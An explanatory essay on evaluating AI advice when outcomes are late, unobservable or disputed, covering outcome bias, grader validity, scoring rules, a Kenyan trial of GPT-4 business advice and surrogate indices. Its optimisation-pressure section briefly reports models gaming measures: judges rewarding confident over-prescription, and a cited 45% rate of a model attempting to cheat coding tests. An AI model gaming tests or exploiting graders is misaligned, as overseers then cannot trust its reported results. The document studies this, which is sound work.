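# Judging AI advice and actions when the outcome comes late, cannot be compared, or is disputed

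## Why a result may not show whether advice was good

People check most advice by waiting to see what comes of it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give a lot of advice that cannot be checked this way, such as business strategies, policy recommendations and choices of research direction. The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions with software tools, when the value of the whole chain becomes clear only at the end, or never. An assessor who has to decide today whether to trust such output needs a stand-in, which is a measure used in place of the outcome the assessor cares about. Possible stand-ins include expert ratings, early sales figures, the price in a betting market and a supervisor's approval of each step. How well a stand-in works depends a lot on why the real outcome is unavailable.

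Suppose an Austrian maker of kitchen equipment asks an AI system whether to start selling in Poland, and the system recommends it. The firm signs a ten-year lease on a warehouse and hires forty people. Three years later, the Polish branch shows a profit of €2 million. There are four separate reasons why that profit may not show whether the advice was good.

The firm's profit was a *delayed outcome*, one that arrives too late to guide the decision to trust or use the output. For three years the firm could judge the advice only by the argument for entry, and it presumably kept asking the system other questions during that time. The vendor may well have replaced the model by the time the profit came, so the profit would be evidence about a system no longer in use. Some evaluators shorten the wait with a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome.

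The *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under the option not taken, which here was staying out of Poland for three years. No one ever observes this outcome for a single decision.

People also dispute what counts as success. The sales director points to market share, the finance director to a poor return on capital, and the works council to jobs that moved from Graz to Łódź. They can agree on every figure in the accounts and still disagree about whether the entry succeeded, which makes its result a *contested outcome*.

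The firm also cannot get out of the lease. This prevents it from using what it learns about the advice, though it doesn't make the advice harder to judge. A firm that could leave Poland after a month at no cost would have little need to know beforehand whether the advice was sound.

These obstacles don't always occur together. An election forecaster has to wait for the result, but can then score the forecast without knowing what would have happened otherwise, and few people dispute the count. A web shop that shows a new price to a random half of its visitors can compare it with the old price within days and withdraw it the same afternoon.

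Now suppose the firm asks the same system for code that computes Polish value-added tax. Its programmers run the code against cases with known answers, see within seconds whether it passes, and can delete a failed attempt without harm. A pass is evidence that the code works, but not proof, since tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, reports that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. It ranks checking signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and observes that demonstrated improvement follows the ranking. A strong record on code is therefore rather weak evidence about the quality of market-entry advice.

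### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians represent the missing alternative by assigning two numbers to each decision. Let Y(1) be what the firm's money and people earn if they go to Poland, and Y(0) what they earn if they do not. The effect of entering is Y(1) − Y(0). The accounts show that Y(1) is €2 million. If the firm would have earned €0.5 million by staying out, entry gained it €1.5 million. If it would have earned €3 million, entry cost it €1 million. The Polish accounts are identical in both cases, and a closer audit of the branch would only add detail about Y(1).

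Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. We cannot observe the same unit's response to both a treatment and a control, so we cannot observe the treatment's effect on that unit. One of his examples is a fourth-grade child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. No score exists for that child under the standard programme in the same year.

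Holland described two ways around the problem. His "scientific solution" assumes that something stays constant. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that the switch caused it, because the lamp would surely have stayed dark otherwise. They would no longer be sure if the lamp had been flickering all evening. The Austrian firm could likewise assume that its earlier profits at home would have continued unchanged, but it cannot test that assumption.

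His "statistical solution" replaces the effect on a single unit with the average causal effect over many, T = E(Yt) − E(Yc). Some units receive the treatment and others the control, and the difference between the group averages estimates T. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and researchers have used it in a trial of AI business advice in Kenya. But an average does not show whether a particular piece of advice was good, so an adviser that helps firms on the whole may still have been wrong about Poland.

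Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. With advice, it is easy to confuse two comparisons, entering Poland versus staying out, and deciding with the AI system versus deciding without it. If the firm's board had already decided to enter, the entry may have earned millions even though the advice changed nothing. Anyone deciding whether to keep paying for the system needs the second comparison.

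### How much one result is worth

Suppose that half of all such decisions succeed without the adviser and 60% succeed with it. How many decisions would a trial need in order to detect the difference? Researchers conventionally ask for 5% significance, so that a useless adviser produces a false alarm in only one trial in twenty, and for 80% power, so that a real gain of this size shows up in four trials out of five. These two demands correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of decisions in each arm of the trial is roughly

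n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384.

A common variant, which pools the two arms when it sets the significance threshold, gives 388, or roughly 390 decisions with the adviser and 390 without. Halving the gap between the success rates roughly quadruples the number required, so if the adviser adds five points instead of ten, each arm needs about 1,560 decisions. A firm that knew the unaided success rate was exactly 50% would not need a control arm, but it would still need about 194 decisions with the adviser. All these figures assume that decisions succeed or fail independently. Several hundred market entries during the same recession provide much less information than the same number of independent decisions.

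The same arithmetic shows how much a single result should count. If someone initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to be useless (50% success) or good (60% success), one success should raise their estimate of the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. One failure should lower it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. So the result of the Polish venture should hardly change the firm's opinion of its adviser.

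### Outcome bias

People tend to give too much weight to how a decision happened to turn out when they judge whether it was good, a habit called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The questionnaire included two versions of this case, placed well apart, with the same odds and the same decision. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other.

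Across seven such pairs, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. This probably understates the effect, because many students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias, as did each of the four who believed they had ignored the outcome.

A larger study found the same effect as the one with twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 692 people online rated the decision to perform the heart operation, each after reading only one ending. The mean rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought outcomes should count, but the gap was still 0.75 points among the 44 who did not.

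People still judge a decision by how things turned out when they know what the rejected option would have brought. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey used money gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so they could reveal what the rejected option would have paid. Participants judged a man who took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, they rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have won, although he knew the same odds both times.

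Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes are sometimes relevant. When the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the reasoning was bad, and the judge can learn something about the odds from the results of similar decisions. Both points apply to AI advice, since users often have little idea what the system took into account. But a bad result is weak evidence, for the reasons in the calculation above.

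### Judges who agree and judges who are right

One remedy is to grade the reasoning without looking at the result. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Apodex, takes this approach to AI systems that carry out long investigations, partly because the outcomes of the most valuable problems may take months or years to arrive. Graders score the recorded steps on qualities such as use of evidence and attention to rival hypotheses, without knowing which system did the work or whether the answer was correct. A separate check uses the outcome only to catch fabrication. Without the result, however, the scores depend entirely on the graders' judgment.

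Graders' judgements can lack *reliability*, which is agreement between judges, or *validity*, which is agreement with the truth. Five consultants who attended the same business school might all approve the Polish venture, and their judgement would be reliable whatever Polish customers then did. Reliability is measured much more often because it takes only a second judge, while measuring validity requires the correct answer, which is missing.

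*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using trained human annotators to test validity. GPT-5.4, a large language model (LLM), analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three other LLMs then graded how complete each step of the analysis was, using the court's own reasoning as a reference. The LLM judges agreed with each other moderately well, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their rank correlations with the students' average grade were only 0.16 to 0.33. The sample is small, and the students' grades were so tightly bunched near the top of the scale that no judge's grades could have correlated very strongly with them. Students and LLMs did agree on which of three prompting methods produced the best analyses. The grades for reasoning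 had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model correctly predicted the court's ruling. That comparison is also weak, because always guessing "violation" would have been right 77% of the time, as often as the model was under two of the three prompts.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges assessed whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty, and on a subsample of 50 items all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. Across the four judges, 54 verdicts were more lenient than that clinician's and 11 were stricter. Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that judges err independently. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the average of k judges has error variance σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k). With r = 0.5, the average of four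 judges has 62.5% of a single judge's error variance, and no panel can get below 50%. Averaging does not reduce leniency that all the judges share. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves the general point that a judge's reliability and validity, as the paper defines them, place no bound on each other.

### Optimisation pressure

Training or selecting a system on an inaccurate measure makes the problem worse, because the system tends to exploit the measure's errors. This tendency is called *optimisation pressure*, and it can occur without anyone intending it.

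Picking the strategy that a judge scores highest is enough to make the judge overrate it, on average. Suppose each score is the strategy's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten strategies will on average score about 2.2 points above the mean, half from quality and half from error. The best-scoring of a thousand will average about 4.6 points above the mean, again half from error. The larger search finds a better strategy, but the judge overrates it by about 2.3 points instead of 1.1. If large errors are much more common than outstanding quality, the winner's high score in a wide enough search will be almost entirely due to error.

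Different judges make different kinds of errors. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared AI advisory systems that recommend a series of interventions, and an LLM judge ranked the system with the worst outcome score first. That system recommended too many interventions in fluent, confident language, and LLM judges tend to reward length and confidence. The outcome scores came from a reference procedure, not real events, so the finding needs replication. Still, a vendor who trained a system on that judge's preferences would teach it to over-prescribe.

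Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about human reviewers in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The problem also occurs in code. The paper cites Anthropic's own figures for its model Claude Opus 4.7, which by default attempts to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

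### Paying for honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for scoring probability forecasts under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best-known example gives a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the adviser believes that the Polish venture has a 70% chance of making a profit. Reporting 0.7 honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and hedging down to 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and o, without squaring, its average would be 0.42 for the honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for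 a report of 1.0, so the adviser could lower the expected penalty by feigning certainty.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, and it also separates well-informed forecasters from ignorant ones, but only slowly, over many forecasts. Misjudging a probability by ten points adds an average of 0.01 to the penalty per forecast, while luck can make the penalty for a forecast of 0.7 either 0.09 or 0.49. The rule also needs an outcome to score a forecast. If an adviser gives one probability of profit for entering Poland and another for spending the money at home, the rule can score only the forecast for the option the firm takes. Conditional markets have the same problem because they cancel all bets unless someone takes a stated action.

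### Safety cases

The obstacles matter most when someone has to certify an AI system before its release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a familiar kind of machine, the evidence can include years of operating records. A new AI model has no such record, and whether it does serious harm once people rely on it becomes clear only after release, when the harm may be permanent. Bowkis and colleagues stress that most fields correct their misjudgements by trying things and seeing what fails, but with AI an over-optimistic assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the mistake. The assessor must therefore rely on indirect evidence available before release. If the system is also more capable than the assessor, it may produce arguments that the assessor cannot follow and errors that the assessor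 does not recognise.

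## A randomised trial of AI business advice in Kenya

Business advice is hard to check, but researchers have measured the results of AI advice for one group of business owners. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI adviser to a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya and compared the revenue and profit of the two halves (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, *Management Science*). They could not establish any effect on the average owner. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

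### How the trial worked

The trial ran from May to November 2023. The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, most often in food, clothing or farming. Average profit was 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $120.

After three surveys of revenue and profit, the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive the AI assistant and 318 to a control group. They did this separately for men and women and for different levels of past performance, so that the two groups would be similar in both respects.

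Owners used the assistant through WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Its instructions, which Otis and colleagues print in their online appendix, were to answer each question with three to five practical, inexpensive strategies. An owner could then type a number to learn more about one of them. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

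The control group received links to free training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers intended the guides as a placebo, because earlier studies had found that people rarely read them. If only one group had received help, its members might have felt obliged to report good results.

In four follow-up surveys over about two months, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month. The researchers capped extreme values, expressed these four figures in standard deviations (a measure of how widely owners differ) and averaged them into an index. About 97% of owners completed every survey. A high dropout rate could have distorted the comparison, for instance if owners of failing businesses had stopped answering in only one group.

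### Two opposite effects

The main test split owners into weak and strong groups at the median of their performance before the trial. The published paper reports a gap of over 0.20 standard deviations between the assistant's effects on the two groups. An earlier version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), had slightly different estimates, which the table gives with their 95% intervals. These intervals show how far chance could have moved each estimate. The interval for the gap comes from the February 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues.

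| Owners | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 3% to 4% better |
| Weak before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% worse |
| Strong before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% better |
| Gap between weak and strong | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The loss among weak owners is fairly well established. The gain among strong owners is larger but less certain, because their profits vary much more, and its interval just includes zero. Averaging the two gives the small overall effect of 0.05, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the assistant had very little effect.

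The average effect also depends on who takes part. Half the owners in the trial were strong by definition. On the estimates in the table, the average effect would fall to zero if only 32% of owners were strong, and below that it would be negative. A charity that offered the same assistant only to struggling businesses should expect it to harm them on average, at least if they resembled the weak half of the trial.

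### What randomisation recovers

Because chance decided who received the assistant, the two groups would have earned about the same on average without it. Their earlier monthly profits were similar, at 19,010 shillings in the AI group and 20,097 in the control group, and chance easily explains the difference. The control group's later earnings therefore show roughly what the AI group would have earned on average without the assistant, though not what any single owner would have earned.

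The trial also compares having an adviser with not having one, so the researchers counted every owner they gave access to, including the 41 who never sent the assistant a message. Leaving those 41 out would have biased the result, because owners who ignore an adviser may differ from those who use it, and nobody can tell which owners in the control group would have ignored it too.

The trial does not show which owners the assistant harmed. A 10% average loss among weak owners could mean that each lost 10% or, if they all earned the same to begin with, that a fifth of them lost half their income and the rest lost nothing. The spread of earnings offers some clues, and Otis and colleagues found that a handful of extreme cases did not produce the result. But a weak owner who lost money after using the assistant might have lost more without it.

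### Similar advice, different choices

If experts had rated the assistant's advice in place of a trial, their ratings would probably have missed the split between weak and strong owners, because the two groups asked similar questions and received similar answers.

Otis and colleagues tested this by training a statistical model to guess from an owner's messages whether that owner was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 52% for always naming the larger group. A second model, which used the assistant's replies, was right 48% of the time. Experts who gave the replies to both groups the same marks might have judged the text correctly, but they would have had no reason to expect the advice to help one group and harm the other.

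Weak and strong owners used the advice differently. The average user received about two dozen suggestions, and in follow-up surveys, owners in both the treatment and control groups described any changes they had made. In the control group, 41% of weak owners mentioned discounts or advertising. Access to the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points, but produced no such increase among strong owners.

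Strong owners with the assistant used about 20% more uncommon words to describe their changes than strong owners without it, which suggests that their changes were more specific to their businesses. They were also about 10 points more likely to mention the assistant. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

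Otis and colleagues conclude that strong owners could judge which advice suited them. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that results differed between strong and weak owners. The researchers randomised access to the assistant, but the owners chose which suggestions to follow, so the trial cannot show that discounts and advertising caused the losses.

Otis and colleagues report in their appendix that 55% of strong owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising without any prompting from the assistant, which complicates the explanation. The assistant only raised the rate at which weak owners mentioned them to about the rate already normal among strong owners. Perhaps discounts suit businesses with healthy profit margins and hurt those without them. Strong owners may also have had more money to carry out the advice properly, whatever their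 judgement.

Otis and colleagues first explained the result differently. In their February 2024 draft, they argued from the same conversations that weak owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy. They later dropped this explanation, but their estimates of who gained and who lost stayed the same. Those estimates come from the random assignment and do not depend on either explanation.

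### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

The appendix includes two full conversations, which help show why someone reading the advice would struggle to predict its effect. One is with a milk seller from the weaker half of the sample. After his supplier raised prices, he raised his own and lost some customers. The assistant listed five strategies, and he asked for more on flexible pricing. The next reply included loyalty points, "buy one get one free" offers and a free litre for anyone who bought ten.

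Whether the free litre is a good idea depends on his margin. Suppose he buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60, making a profit of 100 shillings on ten litres. Giving away an eleventh litre costs him 50 shillings, which halves his profit, so he would need to sell twice as much to make up for it. If he paid only 30 shillings a litre, the same offer would reduce his profit from 300 shillings to 270, which a few extra customers could cover. The assistant never asked what he paid for milk, and he never mentioned whether he tried the offer.

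He later asked what else he could sell, and chose other dairy products from the assistant's suggestions. He then reported that he could not find a reliable supplier and that customers did not like the new products. When he wrote again to say that yoghurt had not worked, the assistant's suggestions included cheese, home delivery and ice cream.

The other conversation is with the owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, who belonged to the stronger half. The owner received a similar list, including a loyalty scheme and a more distinctive menu, but objected that unusual dishes would cost more and that most customers had low or middle incomes. When the owner asked how many customers a new menu might gain or lose, the assistant answered that this was hard to quantify without specific data and offered some general points instead.

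The owner then tried a new special meal, reported that the returns were "quite fair" and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant recommended introducing new dishes one at a time and asking customers what they thought. The owner pointed out that many customers were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not be a good guide.

The second conversation may show better judgement, but these are only two conversations out of 281, and neither is reported with the owner's later profits. Outcome bias will also make readers judge the advice to sell yoghurt more harshly once they know that the yoghurt failed. The milk seller might have lost even more customers if he had kept selling only milk.

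### How much the trial could detect

The assistant may still have helped on average, even though the trial found no clear average effect. The interval of −0.06 to 0.16 implies a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate) of about 0.056. At 5% significance and 80% power, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is about 2.8 times that, or 0.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to an improvement of roughly 10% to 14% in revenue and profit. Otis and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that found in-person training raised profits by 10%, and their trial could easily have missed an average benefit of that size.

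A much smaller benefit would still have been worth having. The draft reports an estimated average gain in profit of 3.2% to 4.4%. For the average owner, 4% of profit is about $5 a month. David Holtz, one of the researchers, estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant once it is built, according to Columbia Business School. A real gain of this size would repay that cost within a month or so, but detecting it reliably would take about ten times as many owners, or more than 6,000. The trial is evidence against much larger gains, such as the 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations that earlier experiments found when people used AI for writing and customer support.

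Subgroup findings deserve suspicion because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will find a difference somewhere by chance. Otis and colleagues guarded against this fairly well. They registered three splits in advance, by past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Only past performance made a clear difference, and it remained significant after a correction for testing all three.

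The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The estimate is nearly 0.25 standard deviations in another version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 0.27 in the working paper and over 0.20 in the published paper. The researchers had also registered four versions of their performance index, but set aside two that used a transformation similar to a logarithm. They had a good reason, because that transformation gives enormous weight to businesses that report zero earnings. But those two versions also produced the weakest results, so the exact percentages remain uncertain.

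The researchers did not check the owners' figures against accounts. Owners with the assistant may have exaggerated their success to please the people who gave it to them, although this would not explain why weak owners reported doing worse. The assistant's frequent advice on budgeting may also have led some owners to notice costs they had overlooked, which would lower their reported profit without any real loss. However, the working paper found the same pattern in revenue, which owners reported before subtracting costs.

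According to the appendix, 38% of the control group had been using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. (This conflicts with the article for managers, which reports that 80% of owners had never used a generative AI tool.) If some of the control group kept using ChatGPT for business questions, the trial measured the benefit of this assistant over the AI help that people could already get, which may be smaller than its benefit over no AI at all.

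Two months is also a short time to judge a business strategy. A discount may lose money in September but win a loyal customer whose purchases make up for it by March, while a new product line may sell well only until the neighbours copy it. Otis and colleagues also acknowledge that widespread use of AI advice could increase price competition and lower everyone's profits. Their trial could not measure that effect because its few hundred users were spread across a country of more than 50 million people.

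### Newer models and decisions that happen once

The trial used GPT-4, a 2023 model that much more capable models had replaced by the time the paper appeared in print. A newer model might ask the milk seller about his margin before suggesting a discount, but it might also make an unsuitable suggestion more persuasive. Holtz told Columbia Business School that the assistant was "just a few tweaks away" from probably helping the overwhelming majority of people, and mentioned some evidence that human coaches can help users apply AI advice. The trial tested neither the tweaks nor the coaches, so its results do not support that optimism.

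A more recent experiment found the opposite pattern, but it did not measure business results. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, randomly assigned 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to solve a business problem online with or without an AI assistant, and paid them for good work. The assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less education. The gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had improved the less educated participants' work without helping them catch up in skill.

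The two results are compatible. A participant in the online experiment could do well by submitting a good answer to a problem that someone else had set, while a Kenyan owner had to decide which problem to raise, choose among the suggestions, pay for the changes and live with the consequences. The online experiment also grouped people by education, and the Kenyan trial by past business performance. Still, the comparison suggests that a vendor should not present success on set tasks as evidence that its system gives good business advice.

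Researchers cannot always choose at random who gets an AI adviser, especially once a tool is freely available. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) studies new digital businesses by comparing kinds of venture that use generative AI more or less heavily, before and after the tools became widely available. Unlike a randomised trial, this comparison must assume that nothing else changed at the same time and affected those kinds of venture differently.

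Some decisions have no comparison group. A government that asks an AI system whether to leave a currency union will make that decision once, and there are not several hundred similar governments to assign at random. It could first test the system on smaller decisions, for instance by giving it to a random half of the country's town councils. This would show whether councils do better with the system, but the government would still have to assume that the result applies to a much larger decision of a different kind.

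Where a trial is possible, assessors can use it to judge a system more capable than they are, because they don't have to understand the advice. The researchers in Kenya could measure the effect on profits without knowing whether yoghurt was a good idea. But they could detect the harm only after weak owners had suffered it. Otis and colleagues defend the trial on the grounds that nobody knew beforehand which group would do better, and that it was preferable to find out with a few hundred owners than with millions. That defence is reasonable when the likely harm is a few poor months for a small business, but it would not justify a trial in which a single failure could cause permanent damage far beyond the participants.

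## Predicting long-run effects from early measurements in job training and at Netflix

A longer trial than the one in Kenya could show whether a change of strategy works over several years, but most owners would have decided whether to rely on the assistant long before the results came in. Surrogates can give a quicker answer, though researchers need a way to combine several early measurements into one prediction and a reason to trust that prediction.

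*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for predicting long-run effects from early measurements and tests it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. Researchers at Netflix tested a simple version on 200 of the company's experiments. The method did fairly well in both tests, but it depends on assumptions that can fail badly, and they are more likely to fail when someone trains an AI system to raise the early measurements.

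### How the index works

The method needs two sets of data. The first, from a new experiment, shows who received the treatment and how everyone was doing soon afterwards, but not the long-run outcome. The second, from older records, shows people's early measurements and long-run outcomes, but need not show who received any treatment.

Suppose a city wants to know whether a new training course will raise employment over the next nine years. An analyst uses the older records to fit a formula, called the *surrogate index*, that predicts nine-year employment from early employment, early earnings and background characteristics such as age. The analyst then applies the formula to everyone in the new experiment and compares the average prediction in the treatment group with the average in the control group.

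Let S stand for the early measurements, X for characteristics recorded before the treatment and Y for the long-run outcome. The index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, old data],

which is the average long-run outcome of people in the old data with early measurements s and characteristics x. In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect is

τ = average of μ(S, X) in the treatment group − average of μ(S, X) in the control group.

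If the formula is linear, the calculation is simple. Suppose that in the old data each extra point on a maths test goes with $200 more in adult earnings per year, and each extra point on a reading test with $100 more. A teaching programme that raises maths scores by three points and reading scores by one has a predicted effect of 3 × $200 + 1 × $100 = $700 a year. The weights come from the old data, so nobody has to guess how much a point in reading should count relative to a point in maths.

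### Three assumptions

The estimate is correct on average if three assumptions hold. One is *unconfoundedness*, which means that treatment in the experiment is as good as random after adjusting for the background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.

*Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements. People with the same background and early results must then have the same long-run outcome on average, whether or not they received the treatment. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise adult earnings by improving skills that test scores do not capture. An index that used only test scores would miss that part of the benefit.

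Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the early measurement and the long-run outcome. Motivated people may find jobs quickly and keep them for years, so early employment in the old data predicts later employment partly because it is a sign of motivation. If a programme finds jobs for unmotivated people without making them more motivated, the index will overstate its long-run effect.

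*Comparability* means that the link between early and late results is the same in the experiment as in the old data. An analyst who fits the index on records from an economic boom, when people kept their jobs easily, may be too optimistic about a programme that runs during a recession.

The analyst cannot test these assumptions with the two sets of data alone, because the experiment lacks the long-run outcome and the old records lack the treatment. Athey and colleagues prove that the core conditions together have no testable implications in this setting. To find out whether the method works, researchers need an experiment that ran long enough to measure the long-run outcome.

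### Nine years of job training in California

California's Greater Avenues for Independence programme (GAIN) helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties, and other researchers later obtained 36 quarters of employment and earnings records for four of them. Riverside County took a "jobs first" approach and encouraged people to accept any job they could find. The other counties emphasised training more.

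Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as a new experiment whose long-run results had not yet arrived. It had 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the programme there. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter so far. They compared the index's prediction with the actual result in Riverside, where the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

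| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect. Assuming that the effect so far would continue would have given a prediction of 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index allowed for this because many people in the other counties who had jobs early on did not keep them. It also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249.

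The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which the index is based on. Without those quarters, the true average effect over the remaining seven and a half years is about 5.3 points, and the estimate from the index is about 5.0. The index therefore predicted the effect in the later years nearly as well as it predicted the nine-year average.

It is harder to know how many quarters of data are enough. The index predicted an effect of 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results, but a county official in 1990 would not have known which prediction to trust. The researchers propose a public library of indices that would record how much early data was enough in past studies of each kind of programme. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the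 GAIN data with a related method and finds that the index is more accurate with 32 quarters of data than with 16, and when it includes earnings and welfare receipt as well as employment.

Athey and colleagues also used the held-back data to test the assumptions directly. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of data, but they found no sign that it failed with six. Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside later had employment rates about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early results, and chance does not easily explain the gap.

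The index could still predict the programme's effect because an error that is the same for the treatment and control groups cancels out. If everyone in Riverside does 1.1 points worse than predicted, the predictions for both groups are 1.1 points too high, but the difference between them is still right. The predicted effect would have been wrong if an early job had led to much more, or much less, later work in Riverside than elsewhere.

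Without these assumptions, six quarters of data are of very little use for estimating the long-run effect. If Athey and colleagues drop surrogacy but keep the other two assumptions, the nine-year effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they drop comparability instead, it could be anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4 points. In both cases, they cannot tell from the data whether the programme helped or harmed people.

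### Two weeks of data at Netflix

One accurate prediction could be luck. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests from Netflix. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Netflix tested 1,098 new versions of the algorithms that personalise what members see, comparing them with the versions already in use.

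Each test ran for at least 63 days. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the first 14 days of data would have led to the same decision. They used what they call an auto-surrogate, in which the early measurements are of the outcome itself. Their formula weighted each of the first 14 days to predict a member's daily average over the full 63 days. They took the weights either from the same members' behaviour before the test or from a similar earlier test.

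About 95% of the time, the 14-day prediction and the 63-day result led to the same conclusion about whether a new version was significantly better than the old one, significantly worse, or not clearly different.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most new versions make no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the versions worth launching, meaning those that were significantly better after 63 days. The index identified 65% of these versions (its *recall*), and 79% of the versions it recommended were worth launching (its *precision*).

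Suppose a company tests 1,000 new versions and the full test supports launching 100 of them. At 65% recall, the index identifies 65 of those 100 and misses 35. At 79% precision, those 65 are 79% of the versions it recommends, so it recommends about 82, including 17 that the full test would not support. The index therefore disagrees with the full test on 35 + 17 = 52 versions and agrees on about 95%. A manager who never launched anything would agree with the full test on 90% of versions but find none of the improvements.

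Even a perfect index would not score 100%, because the 63-day result also contains some luck. A version that only just passes might fail if Netflix repeated the test. On the other hand, the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two results are bound to agree to some extent. The index's mistakes were fairly mild, as it never recommended a version that was significantly worse after 63 days.

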